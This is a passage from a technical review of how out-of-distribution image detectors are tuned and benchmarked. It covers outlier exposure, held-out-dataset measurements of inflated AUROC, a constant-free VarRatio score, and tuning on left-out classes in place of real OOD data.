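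OpenOOD also tunes CIFAR detectors on near-OOD images, which are harder to detect, and ImageNet detectors on far-OOD images. If a detector's best constants differ for near-OOD and far-OOD data, this tuning will favour its near-OOD results on CIFAR and its far-OOD results on ImageNet.

### Outlier exposure as declared access

Outlier exposure makes no secret of its OOD data. It trains the classifier on labelled ID images and, at the same time, on a collection of outliers for which the right answer is to have no opinion. With K classes, the usual loss is

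L = E_in[−log p(y | x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x)]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second, weighted by λ, is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, 1/K, for an outlier. A CIFAR-10 classifier that fully minimizes the second term gives each outlier a maximum softmax probability of 0.1, so the softmax score becomes a good detector of anything that resembles the outliers.

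Zhang and colleagues report methods of this type in a separate group, and these methods all train on the same outliers. The table compares outlier exposure's AUROC with the best result in each of the other groups. The best method differs from row to row.

| Test data | Softmax baseline | Best post-hoc detector | Best training method without outliers | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0 | 90.6 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
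| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8 | 82.9 | 88.4 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 84.8 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 89.0 |

Outlier exposure has the best near-OOD result in all three benchmarks, but it doesn't have the best far-OOD result in any of them. On ImageNet-200's far-OOD data it does worse than the softmax baseline, which uses no outliers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data help mainly when the test images resemble them. They point out that the outliers used in training for the CIFAR benchmarks are similar to TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. The outliers and TinyImageNet are both subsets of ImageNet, so they are similar even though their categories don't overlap.

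The averages can't show how much of the advantage comes from this similarity. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure beats the softmax baseline by an average of eight points on near-OOD data. This could mean eight points on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, or sixteen on TinyImageNet and none on CIFAR-10. The second result would be much less useful to someone whose unfamiliar images come from elsewhere, so a comparison involving outlier exposure should report the two datasets separately.

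In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested whether the advantage of outlier exposure persists on larger and more detailed datasets. They first used a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 300,000 random images as outliers. Outlier exposure raised the softmax score's average AUROC over six OOD datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%, and AUROC improved on every dataset. But it didn't help when they trained on some TinyImageNet classes and tested on the others. AUROC went from 79.8% to 78.7%.

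They then moved to ResNet-50 classifiers for ImageNet and three specialised datasets (birds, cars and aircraft). Each dataset had an easy and a hard set of unseen classes. The outliers came from either Places or YFCC15M, a large general collection of photographs. The score was the largest logit, and the table gives AUROC.

| Unseen classes | Ordinary training | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
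|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easy | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet, hard | 75.1 | 75.6 | 72.6 |
| Birds, easy | 88.3 | 79.2 | 75.2 |
| Birds, hard | 79.3 | 73.8 | 70.3 |
| Cars, easy | 94.0 | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| Cars, hard | 82.2 | 78.7 | 71.3 |
| Aircraft, easy | 90.7 | 88.4 | 74.2 |
| Aircraft, hard | 82.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 |
| Average | 84.1 | 81.0 | 74.2 |

(The averages here come from the individual results. Wang and colleagues print lower ones for the two outlier columns, 80.8% and 71.1%, which don't match their own entries.)

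Compared with training without outliers, training with Places outliers helped a little on ImageNet and hurt on everything else, and YFCC15M outliers hurt everywhere. Unsurprisingly, a bird classifier didn't learn about unfamiliar birds from photographs of scenes. Since outliers often made the classifier worse, extra data is not always an advantage that a fair ranking has to correct for.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the outliers are to the OOD data, rather than to scale. For CIFAR-10, the training images closest to an OOD test image were usually outliers, but this did not hold consistently for the larger datasets. The researchers also found lower AUROC when the outliers were farther from the OOD data in feature space. Replacing the CIFAR-10 classifier's 300,000 random images with the far larger YFCC15M did not improve outlier exposure. These comparisons involve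 few outlier collections, but they agree with Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD and far-OOD results.

Wang and colleagues' overall average also includes ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. This average rewards a detector for rejecting these images, while OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests penalise it for doing so. The average therefore mixes two aims, although outlier exposure loses with or without these datasets.

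### What the leaderboard column leaves out

OpenOOD's online leaderboard has a column that marks whether a method used outlier data. The column separates outlier exposure from methods trained only on ID images, but it doesn't show how methods were tuned. The top fifteen ImageNet-1K entries in the earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' paper are all classifiers trained without outliers, so the column has the same value for all of them. First place went to ASH, on a network trained with a data-augmentation method called AugMix, and second place went to RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, on a vision transformer. OpenOOD can tune ASH's pruning percentage on OOD images, but RMDS has nothing to tune.

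The label "post-hoc" doesn't show whether a detector uses OOD data either, since it means only that the classifier is left unchanged. OpenOOD's post-hoc group includes both the softmax baseline, which needs no OOD data, and OpenGAN, which used real OOD images to choose between trained models. A more useful column would list the OOD dataset used at each stage and whether it determined a constant, a set of weights or a whole trained detector.

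No column in a results table can show what a designer learned by looking at public test images. All of OpenOOD's test sets can be downloaded, so a designer could try twenty scoring rules on them and submit only the best, with its constants properly tuned on the validation images. To prevent this, an organiser must keep the test images private and run the submitted detectors. Fishyscapes, a benchmark for spotting unexpected objects in street scenes, works this way, and its results table also marks methods that need OOD data. Private test images would still not protect against a detector that suits their particular source if the public tuning images came from the same source.

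### Retuning for every classifier

OpenOOD's rules determine which images a detector may be tuned on, but not how often it should be retuned. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares detectors on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained for ImageNet but by different methods. It notes that the detectors' published default constants usually suit one standard training recipe and could bias a comparison across many, so it searches for new constants using held-out ID and OOD images.

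Retuning did not make the classifiers equally suitable for OOD detection. The standard ResNet-50 had a classification accuracy of 76.2% and an average AUROC of 89.1% over 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets. A newer training recipe from the software library TorchVision raised accuracy to 80.9% but lowered average AUROC to 74.3%.

Rankings also changed. In an analysis of the variance in AUROC, the choice of detector accounted for 7%, the choice of classifier for 10%, and the particular combination of the two for 21%. The combination's share rose to about a third when the analysis left out near-OOD data, on which most detectors do poorly. A detector's rank on one ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence of its rank on another, even one trained on the same images.

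Tuning every detector on the same images for each classifier gives the detectors equal information and avoids penalising any of them for constants chosen for a different network. The results therefore describe detectors whose users have suitable OOD images and repeat the search whenever they retrain the classifier. A user with only ID data would have to keep the default constants or set them another way.

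## Holding out whole datasets to see how much of a fitted gain survives

OpenOOD tunes and tests detectors on separate images, but that doesn't show how many points a detector gains when both sets of images come from the same dataset. Lee and Kang measured this gain in October 2026 by fitting each detector twice, once to half of the OOD dataset it would be scored on and once only to other OOD datasets. When a linear detector using all of a classifier's features was fitted only to other datasets, it lost about three quarters of its gain over a detector without OOD data on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than the detector without OOD data.

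### Two fits scored on the same images

Let T be the set of OOD datasets in a benchmark. Lee and Kang split the ID evaluation images at random into halves A and B, and split each OOD dataset t into halves t_a and t_b. They then calculate two AUROCs for every t:

w(t) = AUROC on B and t_b, after fitting to A and t_a

h(t) = AUROC on B and t_b, after fitting to A and the halves u_a of every other dataset u ≠ t

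The first is the within protocol, and the second is the held-out dataset protocol. Inflation is the average difference:

I = (1/|T|) Σ_t [w(t) − h(t)]

For example, when Textures is the target in the ImageNet benchmark, the within fit uses half of Textures, and the held-out fit uses half of each of the other four datasets. Both detectors are tested on the other half of Textures. Neither detector is tested on images used to fit it, so memorising individual images can't raise either figure.

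Shafaei and colleagues had already scored detectors on a third dataset, and Lee and Kang don't claim to have invented this kind of test. They add a measurement of how the loss depends on how flexible the fit is and what information it uses.

Besides having access to the target, the within fit has to separate only one OOD dataset from the ID data, while the held-out fit has to work for four or five at once. Some of the inflation may come from the held-out fit's compromise among those datasets. A third fit, to all the datasets including the target, would separate the two effects, but Lee and Kang don't report one. The comparison is still useful in practice, because w(t) is the kind of figure that target-tuned papers report and h(t) is closer to what a user would get.

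### Why new images from the same dataset don't expose the problem

Patterns that identify a dataset also appear in its held-out images, and they are easy for networks to find. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained networks to tell which of three large web collections an image came from. On images left out of training, the best-known version was right 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty people with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse the labelled training images.

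Liu and He also split a single collection at random into three "datasets", so there were no real differences between them. When trained on few enough images, a network learned the training set perfectly but was right only about 33% of the time on new images, so testing on held-out images does reveal memorisation.

One of their experiments is close to what a post-hoc detector does. They froze a network that had been trained on ImageNet images without labels, then trained only a linear layer on its features. This layer classified images by source with 76.2% accuracy, although the network itself had not been trained on images from the three collections.

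It is less clear what the networks recognise. Liu and He found that accuracy stayed high after they blurred the images or added noise, and took this as evidence that the networks use more than low-level traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, reply that the collections differ in original image resolution, and that resizing leaves traces which survive blurring and noise. Networks could still tell the datasets apart in a test with computer-generated images that had no meaningful content. When Saleknia and Sabokrou clustered real images by features chosen to reflect content, the clusters matched the datasets little better than chance. This doesn't rule out differences in content, because clustering follows the largest differences between images and a trained classifier can use much smaller ones.

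Either explanation is a problem for a fitted OOD detector, because neither resizing traces nor the most common subjects in a collection show whether an image belongs to a class that the classifier wasn't trained on.

### VarRatio, a reference with no constants

Measuring how much OOD data add requires comparison with a good detector that doesn't use them. Lee and Kang built one from Mahalanobis++, a version of the Mahalanobis detector that first scales each feature vector to unit length. Mahalanobis++ uses only the smallest of the distances d_c(x), where d_c(x) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image x to the mean of class c.

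Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, had noticed that the other distances are informative too. An ID image tends to lie close to one class mean and far from all the rest, so its distances vary a lot between classes. The distances of an OOD image tend to be more even. Their familiarity score rewards variation:

−min_c d_c(x) + α · Var_c[d_c(x)]

They tuned α on OpenOOD's validation images. The best value was 0.05 for a ResNet-50 and 0.1 for a transformer called Swin-B.

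The best value of α depends on the scale of the distances. If every length doubles, the distances grow by a factor of 4 and their variance by a factor of 16, so α must be divided by 4 to keep the same ranking. Lee and Kang compared two ResNet-50s that differ only in their training recipe and found best values of 0.0761 and 0.0073.

Their own score, VarRatio, avoids the constant by taking a ratio. Written so that higher means more familiar, it is

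log Var_c[d_c(x)] − log min_c d_c(x)

Doubling every length now adds log 4 to every image's score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

VarRatio had the highest average AUROC of the eleven detectors Lee and Kang compared, with 89.1% on ImageNet and 80.7% on CIFAR-100, and it beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 classifiers. Lee and Kang reimplemented all the other detectors, so errors in their code could have distorted the comparison. They checked six of the reimplementations against OpenOOD's published results for one ResNet-50. Four agreed to within 0.02 points on near-OOD data, but all six scored 0.13 to 1.30 points lower on far-OOD data. They also gave four of the other detectors the constants that worked best on the test sets, which favours those detectors. The comparison did not include ASH, which Kim and Yoon found to be one of the two best detectors on ResNet-50, though it fails on transformers.

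VarRatio has no constants, but OOD data influenced its form. Kim and Yoon support the variance term with plots that compare ID images with OpenOOD's test sets. If this gave VarRatio a small advantage on those sets, the gains from fitting would look slightly smaller than they are. Lee and Kang don't seem to have tuned the formula further. Adjusting the weight of the variance term and a related constant on the test sets would have added 0.5 points on average on ImageNet.

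### What the fits reported and what survived

The experiments used eleven public ImageNet classifiers, six convolutional networks and five transformers. For CIFAR-100, Lee and Kang trained six convolutional architectures three times each. The OOD data were OpenOOD's five test sets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100.

The smallest fit chooses α in Kim and Yoon's score from 41 values. Larger fits combine between 2 and 13 ready-made quantities, which Lee and Kang call channels, such as the nearest class distance, the energy and the gap between the two largest logits. The largest fits use the classifier's whole feature vector, which typically has 1,024 numbers in the ImageNet classifiers here. A linear fit gives each channel or feature one weight and penalizes large weights. Lee and Kang also tried neural networks.

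In the table, "reported" is AUROC under the within protocol and "surviving" is AUROC under the held-out dataset protocol. VarRatio's figures differ slightly from those above because they come from half the images.

| Fit | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, surviving | Inflation | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, surviving | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 0.00 | 80.84 | 80.84 | 0.00 |
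| One constant, validation tuned | 89.40 | 89.41 | −0.02 | 80.74 | 80.73 | 0.01 |
| One constant, target tuned | 89.91 | 89.39 | 0.52 | 82.28 | 80.75 | 1.53 |
| 2 channels, linear | 89.22 | 88.47 | 0.75 | 81.30 | 79.32 | 1.98 |
| 4 channels, linear | 89.51 | 88.30 | 1.21 | 82.16 | 79.64 | 2.52 |
| 8 channels, linear | 91.69 | 90.04 | 1.66 | 84.93 | 80.46 | 4.47 |
| 13 channels, linear | 92.09 | 90.15 | 1.94 | 85.23 | 80.42 | 4.80 |
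| 13 channels, neural network | 93.37 | 89.84 | 3.53 | 87.62 | 79.77 | 7.85 |
| All features, linear | 98.91 | 91.65 | 7.26 | 94.51 | 74.70 | 19.82 |
| All features, neural network | 99.08 | 91.41 | 7.68 | 94.21 | 74.54 | 19.67 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit to all features has a reported gain of 9.78 points over VarRatio, but only 2.52 points (26%) remain when whole datasets are held out. On CIFAR-100, the reported gain is 13.67 points, but the fit scores 6.14 points below VarRatio on a new dataset.

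The 2.52-point gain is a real benefit of using OOD data. This fit beat VarRatio on all eleven ImageNet classifiers, using only OOD images from datasets other than the target. But on CIFAR-100, no fit in the table had a higher average than VarRatio once the target dataset was held out.

The loss looks worse in FPR95. On ImageNet, the linear fit to all features has a reported rate of 5.0%, but it wrongly accepts 35.3% of OOD images from a new dataset, compared with 41.7% for VarRatio. On CIFAR-100, its rate rises from a reported 26.2% to 79.8% on a new dataset, which is worse than VarRatio's 72.7%.

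The linear fit to all ImageNet features showed inflation on all five datasets, with 15.1 points on SSB-hard, 7.6 on NINCO, 7.0 on Textures, 3.8 on iNaturalist and 2.8 on OpenImage-O. The figure for SSB-hard may be higher partly because that dataset supplies more than half of the OOD images, so holding it out removes most of the fitting data. However, SSB-hard is also the hardest of the five.

The table covers only Lee and Kang's own fits. They didn't run published detectors such as ODIN, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector or VRA-True through the two protocols, so readers can't use the table to correct any particular published score.

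### The constant that did not inflate

A single constant tuned on OpenOOD's designated dataset shows no inflation on average, and Lee and Kang conclude that this common practice is sound.

However, the test could hardly have detected much inflation. On ImageNet, the tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test sets. For the other four, the validation-tuned constant and the constant it is compared with both come from datasets other than the one being tested, so both results are already held out. Only the OpenImage-O result can show the effect of access to the target. If it gained 0.52 points, the average gain from target tuning, the average over the five datasets would rise by only 0.1.

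The result is still reassuring, because it shows that one OOD dataset is about as good as several for choosing this constant. Lee and Kang were also less strict than OpenOOD, since they tuned on half of each designated dataset, about five times as many images as Zhang and colleagues provide, and didn't keep the tuning and test categories apart.

Individual results also varied around the averages. On ImageNet, no classifier's result changed by more than 0.28 points, but on CIFAR-100 the inflation ranged from −1.19 to 0.52 points across architectures.

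The constant adds very little. On new datasets, the validation-tuned score is 0.28 points higher than VarRatio on ImageNet and 0.11 points lower on CIFAR-100. Kim and Yoon got a similar result with a ratio version of their own score, which has no constant. On ResNet-50 it reached 88.40%, against 88.24% for the tuned version.

### The rule on oracle selection

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) sets out the rule on oracle selection in domain generalisation. In that field, a researcher might train a classifier on photographs, paintings and cartoons and test it on sketches. Choosing constants on a validation set of sketches would be oracle selection, because it would use information about the test data.

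They don't consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, but they don't ban it. Besides the disclaimer, they ask researchers to state how they limited access to the test domain, since without a limit one could train on it. They limited themselves to 20 settings per algorithm and did not use the test domain to decide when to stop training. They also warn against comparing oracle results with baselines tuned without an oracle.

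With this limit, the advantage was small. Over seven collections of datasets, choosing constants on the training domains gave ordinary training an average accuracy of 67.0%, and oracle selection gave it 68.9%. Lee and Kang's results show why the limit matters. Choosing one of 41 values on the target dataset inflates AUROC by 0.5 to 1.5 points, but fitting a weight for every feature inflates it by 7 to 20. The two studies measure different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but in both, a choice among a few settings can use only a little information from the data.

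Requiring one setting for several test domains also limits the leak. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) reports that the advantage of oracle selection shrinks as the number of test domains grows, because it is harder for one setting to suit them all.

### Class identity and the number of parameters

Lee and Kang argue that inflation depends mainly on whether the inputs to the fit reveal class identity, meaning which of the known classes an image resembles. They favor this over an obvious explanation, overfitting, in which a detector with more parameters fits its OOD data too closely.

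Suppose many of the plant photographs in an OOD dataset lie near the ImageNet class "daisy". A detector fitted using the distance to each named class can learn to treat closeness to "daisy" as a sign of unfamiliarity. This works on new images from the same dataset, but it doesn't help with a dataset of patterned surfaces, which might lie near "honeycomb", and it makes real daisies look unfamiliar.

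To test this, Lee and Kang compared two linear fits with the same numbers as input. One received an image's distances to all the classes in a fixed order, so each position always referred to the same class. The other received the same distances sorted from smallest to largest, which hides the classes they belong to. In a second comparison, they replaced the 13 channels, none of which reveals a class, with 13 random directions in the feature space, so both fits had 13 weights.

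| Input to the linear fit | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, surviving | Inflation | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, surviving | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distances, sorted | 92.05 | 88.94 | 3.11 | 86.85 | 80.02 | 6.83 |
| All distances, in class order | 98.44 | 90.11 | 8.33 | 92.95 | 76.12 | 16.83 |
| 13 channels | 92.09 | 90.15 | 1.94 | 85.23 | 80.42 | 4.80 |
| 13 random directions | 69.35 | 58.44 | 10.92 | 75.11 | 54.70 | 20.41 |

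In both comparisons, the fitted gain was inflated more on all 17 classifiers when the input revealed class identity. The sorted and unsorted fits have the same number of weights, so that number can't explain the difference in inflation between them.

The random directions make a poor detector, and poor detectors may simply have larger gaps. Lee and Kang address this by comparing pairs of detectors of similar quality. On CIFAR-100, a fit to four random combinations of the sorted distances does almost exactly as well on new datasets as the fit to all the unsorted distances, but its inflation is 4.1 points, compared with 16.8 for the unsorted fit.

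They also varied the number of parameters directly on ImageNet, keeping the 13 channels as input but replacing the linear fit with increasingly large neural networks, up to 540,000 parameters. Reported AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4% while surviving AUROC fell from 90.2% to 89.8%, so inflation grew from 1.94 to 3.55 points. Extra parameters therefore add to inflation, but much less than switching from 13 channels to 13 random directions, which adds about nine points with no extra parameters.

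Inflation also depends on the number of input features. With random directions on ImageNet, it rises to 17.4 points at 128 directions and then falls to 7.3 at the full 1,024. It falls because the reported AUROC is by then close to 100% and has little room to rise. On a scale without that ceiling, inflation keeps growing. Using fewer features is therefore still safer, even though the parameter count alone is a poor guide to inflation.

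A detector with high inflation can still be good. On ImageNet, the fit to unsorted distances has more inflation than the fit to sorted ones, but it scores 90.1% on new datasets, against 88.9%. A user might still prefer it, even though its reported score is less trustworthy. On CIFAR-100 the order reverses.

VRA-True, the detector built from OOD histograms, reaches 99.3% AUROC on ImageNet, close to that of the fits to all features. If it has a separate histogram for each feature, it can respond to class identity much as those fits do, and it could lose much of its lead on a new dataset.

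### A formula for the loss

For linear fits, Lee and Kang derive the loss from the average positions of the datasets. Let Δ_t be the average input to the fit on OOD dataset t minus the average on ID data, and assume that both groups have the same covariance Σ. A linear score with weights w then separates the group averages by this many standard deviations:

d′ = wᵀΔ_t / √(wᵀΣw)

For normally distributed scores, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function.

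The weights that best separate dataset t are Σ⁻¹Δ_t. Substituting them gives

d′ = √(Δ_tᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ_t) = ‖Δ_t‖

which is the length of the displacement, measured relative to the variation in the data. The held-out fit doesn't have Δ_t. It uses Σ⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average displacement of the other OOD datasets, weighted by their numbers of images. Its separation is ‖Δ_t‖ cos θ_t, where θ_t is the angle between Δ_t and Δ̄ in the same geometry. The loss is therefore

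‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t)

For example, when the displacement has length 2, the within fit has an AUROC of 92.1%. If the other datasets point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9, the held-out fit has an AUROC of 89.8%. With a cosine of 0.4, its AUROC is only 71.4%.

These cosines are close to what Lee and Kang measured on ImageNet. The average was 0.91 for inputs that hide class identity and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it. At 13 inputs, the channels' displacement was almost three times as long as that of the random directions (1.61 against 0.55), but the channels inflated less because the OOD datasets pointed in similar directions. Adding features mainly lengthens the displacement, so the number of features matters too.

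Across 274 combinations of input and ImageNet classifier, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured loss. The formula follows from algebra once the score is linear and the covariances are equal, so this impressive match mainly shows that these assumptions are good enough. As Lee and Kang acknowledge, the formula doesn't explain why some inputs carry more information about class identity than others.

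It also can't be used to predict how a detector will do on an unknown source, because calculating Δ_t requires images from the target dataset. It is useful for checking a fit when several OOD datasets are already available.

### More datasets and other kinds of data

The main comparisons have the same outcome on all 17 classifiers, but every classifier was tested with the same five or six OOD datasets. Testing more classifiers would give little evidence about results on a new dataset, and the number of datasets matters a lot.

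Lee and Kang repeated the held-out fits with fewer OOD datasets. For the unsorted distances on ImageNet, inflation was 13.7 points when the fit used one other dataset, 10.6 with two, 9.1 with three and 8.3 with four. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 25.9 points with one dataset to 16.8 with five. On both benchmarks, inflation was still falling at the largest number of datasets, so a fit to twenty varied datasets might lose far less.

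It isn't clear how much adding more datasets would help. On CIFAR-100, the fifth dataset raised the surviving AUROC by 1.5 points, to 76.1%. At that rate, the fit would need more than three further datasets to match VarRatio, and the improvements have been getting smaller. The average cosine between the target and the other datasets also rose slowly, from 0.24 to 0.32.

Two details of the data may have affected the size of the loss. For CIFAR-100, Lee and Kang used all 10,000 TinyImageNet validation images, including images of CIFAR-100 classes, which the first version of OpenOOD left out. A detector fitted to these images learns to reject some objects from CIFAR-100 classes, which could lower its score on every other dataset. For ImageNet, at least three of the classifiers had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard's categories, so SSB-hard was not entirely new to them.

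Lee and Kang tested only image classifiers, but a similar gap appears in text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear classifiers on the activations of language models to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 99.6% in ordinary cross-validation and 91.2% when each dataset was held out in turn. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. This is a supervised task, not OOD detection, and several of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier that recognises one of these datasets can infer the label. But Fomin's comparison isolates the effect of holding out a dataset better than Lee and Kang's, because both fits use many datasets and differ only in whether the target is one of them.

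## Tuning detectors with no OOD data supplied

Lee and Kang found that a constant tuned on one OOD dataset works about as well on others, but somebody still has to supply that dataset. For cases where none is available, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, retrain the classifier without some of the training classes and tune the detector on the omitted images as if they were OOD data. This works well for detectors with one constant. For VRA and PLF, which have three and seven constants, it gives a far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K more than three points lower than tuning on real OOD images does.

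### The choice of tuning set

Mondal and colleagues first used a DenseNet and a ResNet-18 to tune several detectors on different OOD datasets from OpenOOD, and measured FPR95 on each test set. Some detectors' results varied so much with the tuning set that the rankings changed. So even when a benchmark gives every detector the same tuning images, its ranking partly reflects which detectors suit those images.

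The best tuning set also depends on the test data. When Techapanurak and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector for a CIFAR-100 classifier, iSUN, resized LSUN and Gaussian noise were among the best tuning sets for detecting TinyImageNet, while MNIST and NotMNIST were the best for detecting Fashion-MNIST. A user who doesn't know what the OOD data will look like can't choose the best tuning set.

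### Noise and adversarial images

The simplest substitute for OOD data is Gaussian noise, which Sun and colleagues used to tune ReAct. Mondal and colleagues generate noise with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 32, 64 or 128, and clip pixel values to between 0 and 255. They also use adversarial images, made by altering ID images with FGSM and a pixel shift of 0.005, 0.01 or 0.1. Lee and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial images in 2018, although Mondal and colleagues describe such images as new to OOD detection.

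Earlier researchers mostly set the noise level and the size of the shift by hand. Mondal and colleagues tune the detector at each level, test it on fresh images of the same kind, and keep the level with the highest AUROC.

This rule needs no real OOD data, but it favours whichever substitute is easiest to detect, which may be a poor guide to the best constants. If many settings separate noise from photographs almost perfectly, the search gives no basis for choosing one that also works on unfamiliar photographs.

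### Leaving out classes, step by step

For CIFAR-10, the left-out-class method works as follows:

1. Pick M of the ten classes at random, for example cat, ship and truck (M = 3), and train a new classifier on the other seven.
2. Draw several balanced sets of images, with the seven classes as ID data and the three omitted classes as OOD data.
3. Repeat both steps for ten random choices of omitted classes.
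4. Search for the detector constants with the highest average AUROC over all ten classifiers and their image sets.
5. Do all of this for every M from 1 to 5, draw new image sets, and keep the constants from the M with the highest average AUROC.
6. Use those constants with the original ten-class classifier.

Write φ for the detector's constants, N for the number of classifiers and S for the number of image sets per classifier. The quantity to maximise in step 4 is

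A(φ, M) = (1/N) Σ_i (1/S) Σ_j AUROC(φ; classifier i, image set j)

Mondal and colleagues maximise it by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which constants to try next.

Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018) had already treated omitted classes as OOD data in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*. They divided the classes into five groups and trained five classifiers, each with a different group as its OOD data. They kept all five and averaged their scores at test time, whereas Mondal and colleagues need the retrained classifiers only for tuning. Vyas and colleagues also used real OOD images, from iSUN, to choose constants and to decide which saved version of each classifier to keep.

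Omitted classes come from the same collection as the ID images, so a detector can't score well in the search by recognising which dataset an image came from, as it could with a borrowed dataset. Averaging over random choices of omitted classes also makes it harder to tune the detector to any particular kind of object.

Two details of the method are questionable. As written, the algorithm draws its ID images from the classifier's training data, so a detector could score well partly by distinguishing training images from new ones. This ability doesn't help in deployment, where every image is new. The rule for choosing M also compares AUROCs from different tasks, since each M has its own classifiers and OOD classes. A higher AUROC may only mean that the task was easier.

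### Results by number of constants

Mondal and colleagues tuned five detectors. ReAct, ASH and KNN have one constant each, VRA+ (the form of VRA they used) has three, and PLF has seven. KNN scores an image by the distance from its features to those of the K-th nearest training image, and its constant is K. Mondal and colleagues compared the three substitutes on five classifier types, with 27 pairs of classifier type and OOD test set for each detector.

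Going by the printed AUROCs, left-out classes were the best of the three substitutes on 22 of the 27 pairs for PLF, 17 for VRA, 15 for KNN, 13 for ReAct and 4 for ASH. For PLF on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, they were best on all five test sets according to the text, but on only three according to the results table. Noise did better on Textures (95.4% against 90.3%) and very slightly better on OpenImage-O.

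Win counts also don't show the size of the differences. Tuning on left-out classes won all six CIFAR-10 comparisons for KNN, but by less than 0.1 points each. But a bad substitute for OOD data can greatly reduce the performance of a flexible detector such as VRA, whose average near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 87.4% when tuned on left-out classes and 72.2% when tuned on noise.

The next table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC, in that order, for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. The first column of results comes from tuning on real OOD images from the OpenImage-O set that OpenOOD supplies.

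| Detector | Constants | OpenImage-O | Gaussian noise | FGSM images | Left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 77.4 / 93.7 | 77.5 / 93.6 | 76.5 / 90.7 | 77.4 / 92.6 |
| ASH | 1 | 78.2 / 95.7 | 77.8 / 94.1 | 78.2 / 95.6 | 78.2 / 95.3 |
| KNN | 1 | 71.1 / 90.2 | 60.1 / 78.9 | 71.2 / 90.2 | 71.5 / 89.9 |
| VRA | 3 | 77.8 / 94.9 | 67.8 / 92.0 | 76.0 / 88.0 | 75.3 / 91.9 |
| PLF | 7 | 76.8 / 95.3 | 71.2 / 93.4 | 75.0 / 90.3 | 78.1 / 91.9 |

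Tuning on noise works well for ReAct but badly for KNN, which has only one constant to tune. Left-out classes are never the worst choice by a wide margin, which may be their main advantage for someone who can't check the result against real OOD data.

### The claim of no appreciable loss

Mondal and colleagues conclude that their method can replace real OOD tuning data "without an appreciable performance loss". This is about right for detectors with one constant. On ImageNet-1K, ReAct's near-OOD AUROC is 77.44% when tuned on left-out classes and 77.38% when tuned on OpenImage-O, and its far-OOD AUROC falls by one point.

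The claim doesn't hold for the two detectors the method was supposed to help most. PLF's far-OOD AUROC falls from 95.27% to 91.90%, and VRA's falls from 94.89% to 91.85%. On near-OOD data, VRA loses 2.5 points and PLF gains 1.3.

The losses are large enough to change the ranking. On far-OOD data, PLF and VRA both beat ReAct when tuned on OpenImage-O, but ReAct beats both when left-out classes are used instead. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD data, the same change moves PLF from second to fourth of the five detectors and ReAct from fourth to second. PLF's lead over ReAct in these cases therefore depended on having real OOD images to tune on.

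OpenImage-O's tuning and test images come from the same source, which may explain some of PLF's far-OOD loss, but not all of it. Even a perfect score on OpenImage-O would raise PLF's far-OOD average with left-out classes by 3.0 points, less than the 3.4-point gap.

### Whether omitted classes can stand for far-OOD data

Mondal and colleagues expect omitted classes to be hard OOD examples, because they come from the same collection as the ID data. They hypothesise that a detector tuned on hard examples will also detect easy ones.

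The ImageNet results support only half of this. Across two ImageNet benchmarks and five detectors, tuning on left-out classes instead of OpenImage-O raised near-OOD AUROC in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by less than a point, but lowered far-OOD AUROC in all ten. OpenImage-O is far-OOD data, and this pattern does not appear on CIFAR, where OpenOOD tunes on near-OOD images. The best constants for near-OOD data are apparently not always the best for far-OOD data, and a detector with seven constants can be fitted more closely to one kind of data than a detector with fewer.

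Tuning on Gaussian noise has the opposite weakness. With the ResNet-50, noise-tuned PLF beats the version tuned on left-out classes by 1.5 points on far-OOD data but trails it by almost seven on near-OOD data. Tuning on left-out classes and noise together might avoid the trade-off, but Mondal and colleagues don't report trying it.

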